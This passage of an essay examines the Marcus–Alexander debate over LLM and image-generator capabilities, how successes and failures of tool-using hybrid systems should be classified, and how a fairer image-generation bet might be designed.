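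His most useful prediction is a dated one from his 2025 reply to Alexander, that people would still have little trouble finding clear failures of compositionality at the end of 2027. He gave the built-in limits of LLMs as the reason. Finding such failures then would not by itself show that those limits caused them.

Marcus also claims that systems that use tools vindicate his support for hybrid approaches, as he did when language models solved the Tower of Hanoi by writing code. The claim has some merit, because he had called for combining neural networks with symbolic methods for many years, and a Python interpreter is a symbolic system. But interpreters had existed for decades, and the new element was a neural network that could write a suitable program from a description in English. The success is therefore evidence for the neural part as well as for the combination.

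He should also classify successes and failures in the same way. If a language model with a code interpreter is a hybrid when it succeeds, it is still a hybrid when it fails, so its failures count against hybrids too. Likewise, opponents who cite a tool-using system as a success for scaling have to accept that the tools contributed to that success.

### How the errors affect the argument

People who overgeneralise a failure stop investigating a method too early. Someone who had concluded from DALL-E 2's pictures that image generators needed an entirely new kind of AI would have had little reason to try a better language model, the easier option, which Alexander suggested. Once people have blamed the method, they also may not bother to check whether the prompt, the harness or the training data caused the failure.

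Crediting an old model with a new one's success has the opposite effect, because it makes every claim that a model can't do something look like the result of poor prompting. Marcus's report that GPT-4o failed four times to draw five characters is a good observation about GPT-4o. If a 2026 model draws them correctly, someone may say that Marcus just didn't know how to prompt GPT-4o. No tester can fully answer that complaint, so careful testers get no more credit than careless ones.

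Each error also encourages the other. When a critic says "never" and is proved wrong, it becomes easier to ignore their modest and accurate reports. An optimist who announces too early that a problem is solved makes real progress look like hype. Imagen's one correct scene in September 2022 was an improvement on none, but readers focused on objecting that Alexander had declared victory too soon.

Marcus ended his reply by offering Alexander another bet. Chen had already asked, in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, how well the first bet measured a model's understanding of images, and had offered to help create a better test. A more informative bet might use 200 prompts, kept unpublished until the deadline, all with the same number of objects and relations. People would sketch some of the scenes to check that the prompts were clear. The newest model would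 get one attempt per prompt, as would DALL-E 2 and GPT-4o if they were still available. Before anyone saw a picture, both sides would write down whether a system that plans its drawing in stages, or checks it with a second model, still counts as the kind of AI they are betting on.
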